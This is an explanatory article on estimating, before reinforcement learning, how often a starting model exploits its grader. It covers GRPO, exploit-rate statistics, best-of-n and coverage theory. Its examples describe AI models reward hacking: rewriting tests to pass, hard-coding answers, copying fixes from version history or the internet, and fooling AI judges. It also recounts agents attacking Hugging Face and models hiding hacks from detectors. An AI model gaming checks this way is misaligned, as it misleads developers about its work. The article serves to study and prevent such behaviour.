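# Estimating before training whether reinforcement learning will exploit an environment, by sampling the starting model

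## Why estimate exploitability before training

Reinforcement learning is one of the later stages of training a language model. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic procedure scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores are rarely a perfect measure of how well the model did each task. If the model can score well without doing a task, training can make it do so more often. Researchers call this reward hacking.

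A developer about to start a reinforcement learning run has a model, a set of tasks and a *grader*, which assigns the training reward. The grader may be a suite of software tests, a program that compares answers with a key, or a second AI model acting as judge. Before paying for the run, the developer would like to know whether it will teach the model to cheat. A fairly cheap way to start finding out is to draw many outputs from the current model, grade them as training would, and count the ones that earn the reward without doing the task. It is much less clear how well this count predicts what training will do. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2026 and comes from small models.

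A *policy* is the model being trained, and the *starting policy* is the exact checkpoint, or saved version of the model, from which the training run begins. A *rollout* is one complete output or episode sampled from the model.

### What the grader pays for

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a year and returns whether it is a leap year. The grader runs the function on 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and pays 1 if all four answers are right and 0 otherwise. That payment is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the score the output would get from someone who checked for what the developer wants, which here is a function that works for every year. Four possible outputs:

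| What the function does | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the full calendar rule | 1 | 1 |
| Returns "yes" for 2024 and "no" for everything else | 1 | 0 |
| Returns "yes" for every year divisible by four | 1 | 0 |
| Returns "yes" for every even year | 0 | 0 |

An *exploit* is an output that earns the proxy reward without earning the true reward, regardless of intent. The table contains two. The divisible-by-four function is an ordinary beginner's mistake (it gets 1900 wrong), but the grader gives it the same reward as the function that hard-codes 2024.

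In most real environments the true reward is hard to compute; otherwise the developer would train on it. Researchers who want to study the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward therefore build environments where both are easy to compute. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files. One file holds a list of numbers, a target, and a blank for an expression that must reach the target using each number once. The other holds the test, and the model may edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test returns True, which a model can achieve by solving the puzzle, changing the target to something easier, or rewriting the test to always return True. The true reward comes from checking the expression against the original puzzle, and the researchers used it only for measurement, never in training.

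Training depends only on the proxy reward. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of coding models, notes that training reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the reward, just as it would reinforce a real solution.

### One step of GRPO

Khalifa and colleagues trained their models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a popular algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. At each step the trainer takes a batch of prompts and samples a group of outputs for each one from the current model. The grader scores every output. Then, within each group separately, the trainer computes

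advantage = (the output's reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

and attaches that one number to every token of the output, a token being the word or fragment of a word that a language model emits at a time. Finally it updates the model's weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable in their context and tokens with a negative advantage become less probable. Two brakes limit the change: a clip on how much any token's probability can profitably move in one update, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The next step samples from the updated model.

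*DeepSeekMath* sampled a group of 64 outputs per question, while Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) sampled 16 for each of 1,568 prompts, or about 25,000 rollouts per step.

If one output in a group of eight on a hard task earns a reward of 1 and the other seven earn 0, the mean is 0.125 and the population standard deviation, which divides the squared differences by eight, is about 0.33. The rewarded output gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, or about 2.6, and each of the others gets −0.125 / 0.33, or about −0.4. The sample standard deviation, which divides by seven, gives about 2.5 and −0.35. *OR Else* (2026), which restates the formula, notes that the estimate depends on this convention. Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation. For many of its coding tasks, Xiaomi's team starts from the reward minus the group mean, which would give 0.875 and −0.125 here, with the same signs and the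 same seven-to-one ratio.

This calculation doesn't depend on why the one output scored 1, so the step reinforces an exploit just as strongly as a correct solution. The advantage is also large because only one of the eight outputs earned the reward. If four had earned it, each would have had an advantage of only 1.

When every output in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. Each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, whether all eight outputs failed or all eight passed. (The standard deviation is also zero, which is why *OR Else* puts a small floor under it.) Xiaomi's team filters out such groups so that every sample in the batch contributes something. An exploit gets no reinforcement from a group in which it never appears. It also gets none when the other seven outputs are honest successes, because the grader gives all eight the same reward.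 A rewarded exploit is reinforced most strongly on prompts where nearly all other outputs fail.

### Three questions that need different evidence

Calling an environment "hackable" can mean at least three things: that the grader has a flaw, that the starting policy sometimes hits the flaw, or that training will make the hits more frequent. The starting policy may never hit a flaw that exists, and training may not increase the hits that do occur.

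Developers check for flaws by reading the grader's code or searching for exploits. Before its main run, Xiaomi's team had a dedicated "hack agent" search its prepared environments, using known exploits as a guide. The team fixed what the agent found and reran it until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. The agent found many exploits that the team had not seen during training. But a policy that is only trying to fix its assigned bug may never come across most of them, and a deliberate search for exploits doesn't estimate how often it would.

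Sampling the starting policy shows directly whether it hits a flaw, provided it does so often enough to show up in the sample. The *initial exploit rate* is the share of the policy's outputs, over the training prompts, that are exploits. Related measures are whether any of k samples is an exploit (exploit pass@k) and whether the highest-scoring of n samples is one (best-of-n). Shortcuts can be common among agents that work on whole code repositories. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports how often they occurred before its developers added defences: 4.6 to 20.5% for reading the repository's version history, which may contain the finished fix, 2.4 to 19.4% for editing test files, and 1.9% for downloading the reference solution. Shortcuts this common would appear within a few hundred rollouts. These figures are not quite exploit rates, since an agent can read the history and still fail the tests.

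Developers want to know whether training will amplify an exploit, and counting an environment's flaws gives some evidence but doesn't settle the question. Khalifa and colleagues left the same flaw open to eight off-the-shelf models and trained each with reinforcement learning. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit it, while the others got better at the puzzle. In that experiment, the existence of a flaw, even a wide one, did little to predict whether a model would learn to exploit it.

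The researchers then took the models that had not learned to hack and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which involved cheating. The models still began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate of nearly zero, but several picked up the exploit within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at hacking rates between 80 and 90%, while Llama-3.1-8B, after the same fine-tuning, stayed near zero. A model that shows almost no hacking when sampled before reinforcement learning may therefore still learn to hack during it, or may not.

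Higher starting rates are also hard to interpret. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 coding runs on two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and recorded the *onset* of hacking, defined as the first step where at least half of the rollouts hack. A policy with a higher starting rate sometimes took longer to reach onset. Even with the same starting policy, onset changed with the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of rollouts per prompt, and it varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

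The initial rate is still useful. GRPO can directly reinforce an exploit only after sampling one, so the process begins from the starting policy's behaviour. Deng and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Jessica Li (2026) in which the initial frequency of hacking was informative about its onset. Their own forecasting tool, which simulates how hacking spreads during a run, takes as input the starting policy's behaviour on each prompt, which they estimate by sampling. The tool also needs a handful of complete reference runs from the same environment to estimate how training changes behaviour there, so a sample from the starting model is not enough to use it.

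### Why the estimate is worth having early

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then reviewed the training of the models involved and described its findings in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). One training task had asked an agent to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent gained access to the original anyway and copied it into its submission. The copy earned a positive reward, and training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI also reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that this general kind of cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. On July 25, the company stopped all training and inference on the model at issue and on models derived from it.

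OpenAI took that step because of the attack, which it also attributes to impossible tasks in the evaluation, the models' persistence over long tasks and the messages agents sent one another. It is also unclear whether sampling the starting policy would have caught the library exploit, which required the agent to find a vulnerability in the task's setup. But developers want to prevent this kind of training history, in which the policy comes across a flaw, the grader rewards it for exploiting the flaw, and the behaviour spreads.

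Exploitation is easiest to prevent before the run. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in early training and evaluation copied fixes from version history and from leftover copies of the target code. The remedy was mostly cleanup. The developers deleted the revealing history, the build leftovers and the spare copies, and protected the test files. Making the same repair halfway through a run prevents the exploit in later rollouts but doesn't undo what the model learned from earlier ones.

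A spoiled run is also expensive. Xiaomi's team spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model and $0.9 million for its smaller one. For the larger model, sampling rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, weight updates for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%. The only costs of auditing the starting policy are sampling and grading, for perhaps one step's worth of rollouts instead of a whole run's.

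Exploitation can also make the final model worse at the intended task. In the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, some models stopped improving at the puzzle and turned to the exploit, and others gave up correct solutions they had been producing. The harm may spread beyond the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that hacks learned in production coding environments generalised to wider misbehaviour, including sabotage.

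Some developers fight reward hacking during a run. Xiaomi's team set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero, and the logged share of such hacks stayed below 2%. Deng and colleagues warn that building a hack detector into the reward can teach models to hide hacks from it. They also cite Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) as reporting that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace the ability to filter or fix them. Fixing problems late can also mean stopping work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training environments to gain time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which agents operate.

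An audit before training can miss many problems, as the best-documented case of fixing environments during training shows. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model across 147 environments. They audited the environments before launch but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run, after reviewing tens of thousands of sessions every one to three days. In 60 environments, the model could see some form of the reference answer. When the team closed one exploit, the model often switched to another. After the team removed the version history from one set of coding tasks, the model fetched the code or the fix from the internet in 24 of the 66 sessions in a later audit. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

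Zarov and colleagues report that many kinds of flaw were first found in rollouts rather than in code review, and they call the policy "the most thorough auditor". This favours sampling over reading the grader's code. But those rollouts came from a policy that training was already changing, and an audit before training can sample only the starting policy.

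## Measuring how often the starting model exploits a grader

The developer estimates the initial exploit rate, *e*, by dividing the number of exploits in a sample by the number of outputs. Deciding which outputs count as exploits is harder than the calculation, and a count of zero is easy to misread.

### What goes into the rate

For an exploit to occur, the policy has to produce a wrong output and the grader has to accept it. For any one pattern of wrong output, the contribution to e is therefore a product:

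contribution to e = propensity × false-positive rate

A pattern's *propensity* is how often the policy produces it, rewarded or not. Its *false-positive rate*, or FPR, is how often the grader accepts it as correct. If each exploit belongs to exactly one pattern, multiplying propensity by FPR for each pattern and adding up the results gives e. Multiplying a pattern's propensity and FPR by the number of rollouts per training step gives its *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded exploits of that kind per step at the start of training.

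Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured FPR and propensity separately for 14 patterns known to fool AI judges of mathematics answers. They measured the FPR by submitting a fixed string for each pattern as the answer to 471 problems and counting how often the judge accepted it. They measured the propensity by sampling the policy 16 times on each of 250 problems and running rule-based detectors over the 4,000 outputs. One of their starting policies, which they had fine-tuned to produce two of the patterns, answered 2.13% of the time with a bare claim that its advanced algorithms had found the right answer. The judge accepted that claim on 61% of problems, so the pattern contributed about 1.3% to e and had an exposure of 3.3 at 256 rollouts per step.

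Measuring the factors separately lets the developer test a judge on a pattern that the policy almost never produces. After a change of judge, the developer needs to remeasure only the FPR. But the product is less accurate when the strings in the test differ from those the policy produces. Lyu and colleagues found that a string's FPR could differ from the average for its family of patterns by up to 67 percentage points. Where acceptance depends on the details of each output, as with a program that special-cases a few tests, counting rewarded exploits directly is simpler.

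An attempted exploit doesn't always succeed. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, separately counts trials in which an agent took some exploit-like action and trials in which an exploit also earned the reward. Over 1,300 trials, agents persistently attempted exploits, at rates that varied sharply between models, but none of the exploits identified by the audit earned the reward. The audit misses exploits that leave no trace, so its reported rates are lower bounds. The propensity was therefore well above zero, while the observed exploit rate was zero. In that situation, GRPO has no rewarded exploit to reinforce. The attempts are still worth recording because some could succeed with slight changes or against a weaker check.

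A single exploit rate can also combine several kinds of exploit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, argues against pooling exploits of the visible tests with other kinds, such as tampering with the execution environment. It recommends that anyone reporting a rate state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is removed.

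The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, reports overall exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with several models below 1%. The 14 families of patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied were far rarer before any fine-tuning. Together they appeared in only 19 of 174,760 outputs from the original model, about one in 9,200. At that rate, about two in three samples of 4,000 outputs would contain no instance.

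The rate also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. One model that Khalifa and colleagues had trained to hack did so in 96.3% of outputs when it always chose the most probable token, but in 85.0% at a temperature of 1. The rate for another of their models hardly changed. An audit should therefore use the same temperature, prompt format and tools as the training run.

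### The chance of an exploit in a group

GRPO compares outputs to the same prompt, so the developer also needs to know how often a group will contain an exploit at all. *Exploit pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k outputs sampled for a prompt is an exploit. It borrows a measure of coding ability for which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard estimator. They counted correct programs, and an audit counts exploits instead. If n outputs for a prompt include c exploits, and n is at least k, the estimate is

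exploit pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k, drawn from the n outputs, that contain no exploit. The developer computes the estimate for each prompt and then averages over prompts.

Suppose 20 outputs for one prompt include two exploits, and training will use groups of eight. A random group of eight leaves out 12 of the 20 outputs. The probability that the first exploit is left out is 12/20, and if it is, the probability that the second is also left out is 11/19. The chance of missing both is therefore 12/20 × 11/19, or about 0.35, so exploit pass@8 is about 65%.

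Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@8 directly from the observed rate gives a biased estimate. With the observed rate of 10%, the calculation is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. This estimate rises more slowly as the observed rate increases, so an audit that underestimates the rate lowers the estimate by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. If the prompt's true rate were 10%, the true pass@8 would be 57%, but this estimate would average only 51% over many audits of 20 outputs. The unbiased estimator would give 0%, 40% or 65% in audits with zero, one or two exploits, and it would average 57% over many audits.

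The estimate still needs independent draws and a reasonably large sample size n, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out. Chen and colleagues drew 200 outputs per problem for k up to 100. If an agent's sandbox kept files from one rollout to the next, the draws would not be independent, because a later rollout could find an earlier one's work.

Because exploit rates differ between prompts, the probability of at least one exploit in a group has to be calculated for each prompt before averaging. Suppose the policy exploits the grader 10% of the time on ten of 1,000 training prompts and never on the other 990. The pooled rate is 0.1%. With groups of 16, putting that rate into the formula for a single prompt gives 1 − 0.999¹⁶, which predicts at least one exploit on 1.6% of prompts, or 16 of them. In fact, each of the ten exploitable prompts has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, of producing an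 exploit in a given group, so the expected number is about eight prompts, or 0.8%. Both calculations give 16 expected exploits in total, so the groups that contain any contain about two on average. A pooled rate always overstates the expected number of prompts with an exploit, unless every prompt has the same rate.

Real prompts do differ this much. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and at 159 harmful requests that attackers tried to get past models' safeguards. On each prompt, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ implies for a fixed success rate p. Averaged over prompts, performance usually improved much more slowly, because a small fraction of prompts had extremely low success rates. The average at k = 1 is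 a poor predictor of the rest of the curve. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) illustrates this with two imaginary sets of three problems. One has success rates of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and the other 5%, 10% and 25%. With one attempt per problem, the first set averages 53% and the second 13%. With 20 attempts, the first averages 67% and the second 84%.

This affects how to divide rollouts among prompts. In the example with ten vulnerable prompts, a developer with 4,000 rollouts could draw four outputs on each of the 1,000 prompts and would have only about a 1.5% chance of seeing no exploit. Drawing 40 outputs on each of 100 randomly chosen prompts uses the same number of rollouts but raises that chance to about 35%, mostly because the 100 prompts often include none of the ten. Spreading the rollouts across more prompts is therefore better for detecting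 that a problem exists. Estimating pass@16 directly takes at least 16 outputs per prompt, so a sensible compromise is to draw a few outputs on every prompt and then draw more on the prompts where an exploit appeared.

### What a clean sample shows

If n independent outputs contain no exploits, the rate could still be anything from zero up to roughly 3/n. At a rate of e, the chance of drawing n clean outputs is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving gives the largest rate that the sample leaves reasonably plausible:

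upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects that haven't appeared in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact form, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the approximation for samples larger than 30.

The bound is loose for small samples. In one experiment from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), researchers hid a solution file for the word game Wordle at six levels of difficulty and ran each model 30 times per level. Two models used the file in every run at the easiest level and in none at the harder ones. Finding no hacks in 30 runs gives an upper bound of 9.5%. At that rate, about four in five groups of 16 runs would contain a hack, so a reported 0% at one level doesn't show that the behaviour would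 be rare in training.

With 4,000 clean outputs, the bound falls to about 0.075%, which is the figure Lyu and colleagues give for a pattern that never appears in their propensity sample. This treats the outputs as independent draws, but they came from only 250 problems. If a pattern appeared every time on a few problems and never on the rest, extra samples on the same problem would add no information, and the bound would be 3/250, or 1.2%. The right bound lies between these two figures and depends on how strongly exploits cluster within problems.

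The bound also covers only exploits that the developer would have recognised. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were before concluding anything from a count of zero, and the same applies here. If the check catches half of all exploits, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. If nobody thought to look for a type of exploit, it can be common and the count can still be zero.

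Proving that exploits are absent is much more expensive than finding common ones. The training runs of Lyu and colleagues lasted 300 steps of 256 rollouts, or 76,800 rollouts each. Suppose a developer planning such a run wants at most a 5% chance of even one exploit during it, and suppose the rate stays constant throughout. Then:

1. The chance of no exploit in the run, (1 − e)^76,800, must be at least 95%. That requires a rate of no more than about 0.051/76,800, or roughly 7 in 10 million.
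2. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the developer needs about 3/e clean outputs, or about 4.5 million.

The audit would be about 58 times as large as the run, and that ratio stays the same for longer runs. This calculation optimistically assumes a constant exploit rate. Training changes the policy, so even 4.5 million samples without an exploit from the starting checkpoint wouldn't guarantee a run without one. Some estimators can reach rates too small to measure by counting, but they extrapolate and need further assumptions.

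A single exploit during a run does not mean that training has amplified the behavior. Lyu and colleagues started one run from a policy without the deliberate fine-tuning, against a judge that readily accepted several of the patterns. The policy produced five instances in 76,800 rollouts, and no pattern took over. In their main runs where a pattern did take over, the policy had been rewarded for it between 234 and 804 times before onset. If 234 exploits were spread evenly over a whole run, the rate would be 0.3%, and about 1,000 independent samples without an exploit would be enough to rule out that rate.

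That audit takes far less sampling, but 1,000 isn't a safe number to reuse. Training was already reinforcing the winning patterns, so they earned rewards faster than their starting rate implied, and a lower starting rate could reach the same total. The figures also come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model and from patterns the researchers planted, so a developer with a different model doesn't know how many rewarded exploits it takes.

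### Best-of-n as a stand-in for optimisation

The measures so far describe the policy's outputs before any selection. *Best-of-n* adds selection by sampling n outputs for a prompt and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. Increasing n selects more strongly for proxy reward without changing the model's weights, so the developer can see which outputs the grader would favour using little compute.

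Researchers usually measure the strength of that pressure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over outputs from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become than it was under the old one. For best-of-n it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, which comes to 1.8 at n = 16 and 5.2 at n = 512. Many papers had treated this expression as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n becomes, best-of-n can do no more than pick the better one every time, which doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The expression is close to exact when every output is so improbable that the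 same one is unlikely to turn up twice among the n, and when no two outputs share a score.

Pass/fail graders constantly produce ties. Let h be the honest solve rate, the share of outputs that pass because they did the task, and e the share that pass by exploiting the grader. Best-of-n can at most restrict the policy to passing outputs, which make up a share h + e, so the divergence levels off at log(1/(h + e)). With h at 20% and e at 0.1%, the ceiling is 1.6 nats. At these rates, increasing n beyond a few dozen samples adds almost no optimization pressure.

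If ties are broken at random, the output that best-of-n selects is an exploit with probability

(1 − (1 − h − e)ⁿ) × e/(h + e)

The first factor is the chance that at least one of the n outputs passes, and the second is the share of passing outputs that are exploits. Increasing n raises the first factor but doesn't change the second. The table gives the result for an exploit rate of 0.1% on an easier and a harder prompt. Its last column is for an exploit that outscores every honest answer.

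| n | Pass/fail, h = 20% | Pass/fail, h = 0.1% | Exploit outscores all honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 0.48% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 0.50% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.50% | 43% | 63% |
| Limit | 0.50% | 50% | 100% |

The policy exploits the grader equally often on both prompts, but in the limit the selected output is an exploit 0.5% of the time on the easier prompt and 50% of the time on the harder one. On the harder prompt, honest solutions are as rare as exploits, and a pass/fail grader gives both the same score. An exploit rate therefore means little without the honest solve rate, so the developer should compute both for each prompt before averaging.

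Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this kind of limit on programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the limited tests of the HumanEval benchmark, and then checked them against the much larger hidden test suite of HumanEval+. For most models, they sampled at least 200 programs per task. Some accepted programs failed the larger suite, and the share was higher for weaker models. Resampling until something passed couldn't reduce that share, so it capped the accuracy that a weak model could reach with any amount of computation. (When they speak of a false positive rate, they mean this share of accepted programs that are wrong, or e/(h + e), and not the FPR of a particular pattern.)

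Across a whole set of tasks, more attempts can even increase the share of passing programs that are wrong. Easy tasks produce a passing program early, so passes that take many attempts come mostly from hard tasks, where wrong programs make up more of the passes. Stroebl and colleagues found that when wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a related pattern in mathematics, where the gap between automatic and manual grading persisted as the number of samples grew, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

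With graded rewards, the ranking among passing outputs also matters. If an exploit scores higher than every honest answer, best-of-n selects it whenever it appears, with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. This probability reaches 63% when n equals 1/e and approaches 100% as n grows, however good the policy is at the task. The 20% honest solve rate that held the exploit to 0.5% under pass/fail grading doesn't reduce it here. If the exploit scores slightly below an honest answer, best-of-n selects it only when no honest answer is present, so its share shrinks towards zero as n grows. A developer using a graded reward therefore needs to know where exploits rank as well as how often they occur.

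Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, when no two outputs share a proxy score, the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. In the case they call reward hacking, the average true reward rises up to some n and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured such a fall in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They drew up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, kept the one that a learned reward model scored highest, and checked whether its final answer was correct. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, which contains varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A developer who checked only single outputs, or the best of a handful, would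 have missed most of that decline.

The developer can use one pool of 200 scored outputs per prompt for every n on this curve. The same kind of counting as in the pass@k estimator gives the probability that each output has the highest score in a random subset of size n. For the top output, this is n/200, the probability that the subset includes it. When n is large, the developer only needs to check the true reward of the highest-ranked outputs, because lower-ranked ones almost never have the highest score in a subset.

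However, best-of-n only loosely matches reinforcement learning. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares best-of-n with an idealised policy that earns as much reward as possible within a limit on its KL divergence from the original model, but a GRPO run may not end up at that policy. Best-of-n also leaves the model unchanged, so every new batch contains exploits at the same rate e. In reinforcement learning, a training step that reinforces an exploit can raise that rate for the next batch.

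## Why reinforcement learning amplifies what the starting model already does

A count of exploits in the starting policy is useful only if it bears on what training does next. The argument that it does has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training is *on-policy*, meaning that each update uses outputs the current model has just produced. An output that never turns up in a batch gets no direct reinforcement.
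2. An output's reinforcement grows with how often the policy produces it and with how far its reward exceeds the group's average.
3. So the exploits that are common and well rewarded at the start are the ones most likely to take over.

The premises follow almost directly from the GRPO formula for a single update, but the conclusion is about hundreds of updates in a row, during which the policy and the average reward both change.

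### Outputs the starting model never produces

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the strictest version of the first premise. They group the possible answers to a prompt into a few types and track each type's probability under an idealised GRPO. A type that starts at exactly zero stays at zero. A real language model gives almost any string some tiny probability, so the strict version rarely applies. The practical question is whether outputs too rare to show up in a sample can still become common.

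The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning mostly doesn't enable models to solve new problems comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared models' pass@k for correct answers before and after training. If training only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, the trained model should lead at k = 1 and the starting model should catch up as k grows. The paper tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 answers per problem, and made similar comparisons in coding and visual reasoning. The trained models led at small k, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems at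 k = 128.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and measured it on the 2,000 training problems as it went along:

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Pass@1 more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell by three points. That drop is small, and on another benchmark, MATH500, pass@256 was one point higher at step 150 than at the start. Comparing which problems each model solved gives stronger evidence. One trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and its starting model solved those 19 and four more.

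A weak model given hundreds of attempts will guess some answers correctly. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. The starting model had solved 25 of them, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid derivation.

Two papers from 2026 reach similar conclusions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training, when always choosing the most probable token, but got right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) finds that training mostly helps models finish within their token budget and answer more reliably, and rarely lets them solve new problems. Its test is loose, though, because it counts a problem as new after only eight finished but wrong answers from the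 starting model.

Other results are hard to reconcile with the view that training only reweights what the starting model already does. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of programs. Within 256 samples per problem, the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. In the controlled setting of *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the usual way of solving the hardest problems didn't fit within the token limit. The starting model almost never produced full solutions to those problems, even in 1,024 attempts, but the trained model reliably found them within 16. *KARL* (2026) reports that training search agents raised the best score among k attempts at every k, including on prompts the agents had never solved before. According to *AuXSpec*, Liu and colleagues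 (2025) reported that prolonged training expands the set of solvable problems most where the starting model is weak.

A falling pass@256 doesn't rule out new solutions either. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but over the run the model stopped solving a growing number of other problems, which lowered the overall pass@256.

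The disagreement is partly about what "never" means. A model that fails 256 times on a problem could still have a success rate as high as about 1%, by the rule of three. Training may also reach a new solution in stages, with early updates making an intermediate habit common enough that the model starts to find solutions that depend on it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the debate as unresolved but reports a growing view that training sharpens what the model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

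The first premise therefore holds for each update but not for the whole run. From the first step, training can reinforce an exploit that appears in the sample, but an exploit missing from the sample may still appear later, when the policy no longer resembles the one the developer sampled. These studies also counted correct answers rather than exploits. Rewriting a test so that it always passes is probably easier to find by chance than a new proof, but an exploit that takes ten coordinated actions may not be.

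Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's outputs adds behaviour more dependably than reinforcement learning does, raising pass@k across the whole curve. This fits Khalifa and colleagues' finding that models picked up an exploit after fine-tuning on data that contained a little cheating. An audit therefore needs to come after any fine-tuning.

### Coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give a theoretical account of why rare outputs are slow to find. They start from the policy that training is aiming for, which maximises the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant, β, times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Then they compare that target with the starting policy:

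coverage coefficient = the largest value, over all prompts and outputs, of (probability under the target policy) / (probability under the starting policy)

A small coefficient means good *coverage*, which is when the starting policy already produces whatever the target policy produces, at a comparable rate. If the target policy gives some output half the time and the starting policy gives it once in 10,000 attempts, the coefficient is at least 5,000. Informally, the coefficient is the number of outputs one must sample from the starting policy to get a high reward by chance.

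The main negative result applies to any algorithm that learns about outputs by sampling them from the model. Unless the algorithm has the grader score a large part of all possible outputs, the number of samples it needs grows at least in proportion to the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling set by β. The proof uses one prompt with one hidden output that earns a high reward. The algorithm can either try different settings of the model's parameters until one makes the hidden output likely, which takes exponentially many tries as the number of parameters grows, or keep drawing from the starting policy until the output appears. Seeking out varied outputs can reduce how many the grader has to score, but the algorithm still has to draw the samples.

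Suppose the hidden output is an exploit that earns 1, everything else earns 0, and the starting policy produces the exploit 0.01% of the time. The target policy multiplies the exploit's probability by exp(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. With a weak penalty, β = 0.05, the target policy exploits the grader almost every time, and the coefficient is about 10,000, or one over the starting rate. With a stronger penalty, β = 0.2, it exploits the grader only about 1.5% of the time. A strong enough penalty can therefore keep a rare exploit rare no matter how long training lasts, but Lyu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, and so did Yue and colleagues in their own runs.

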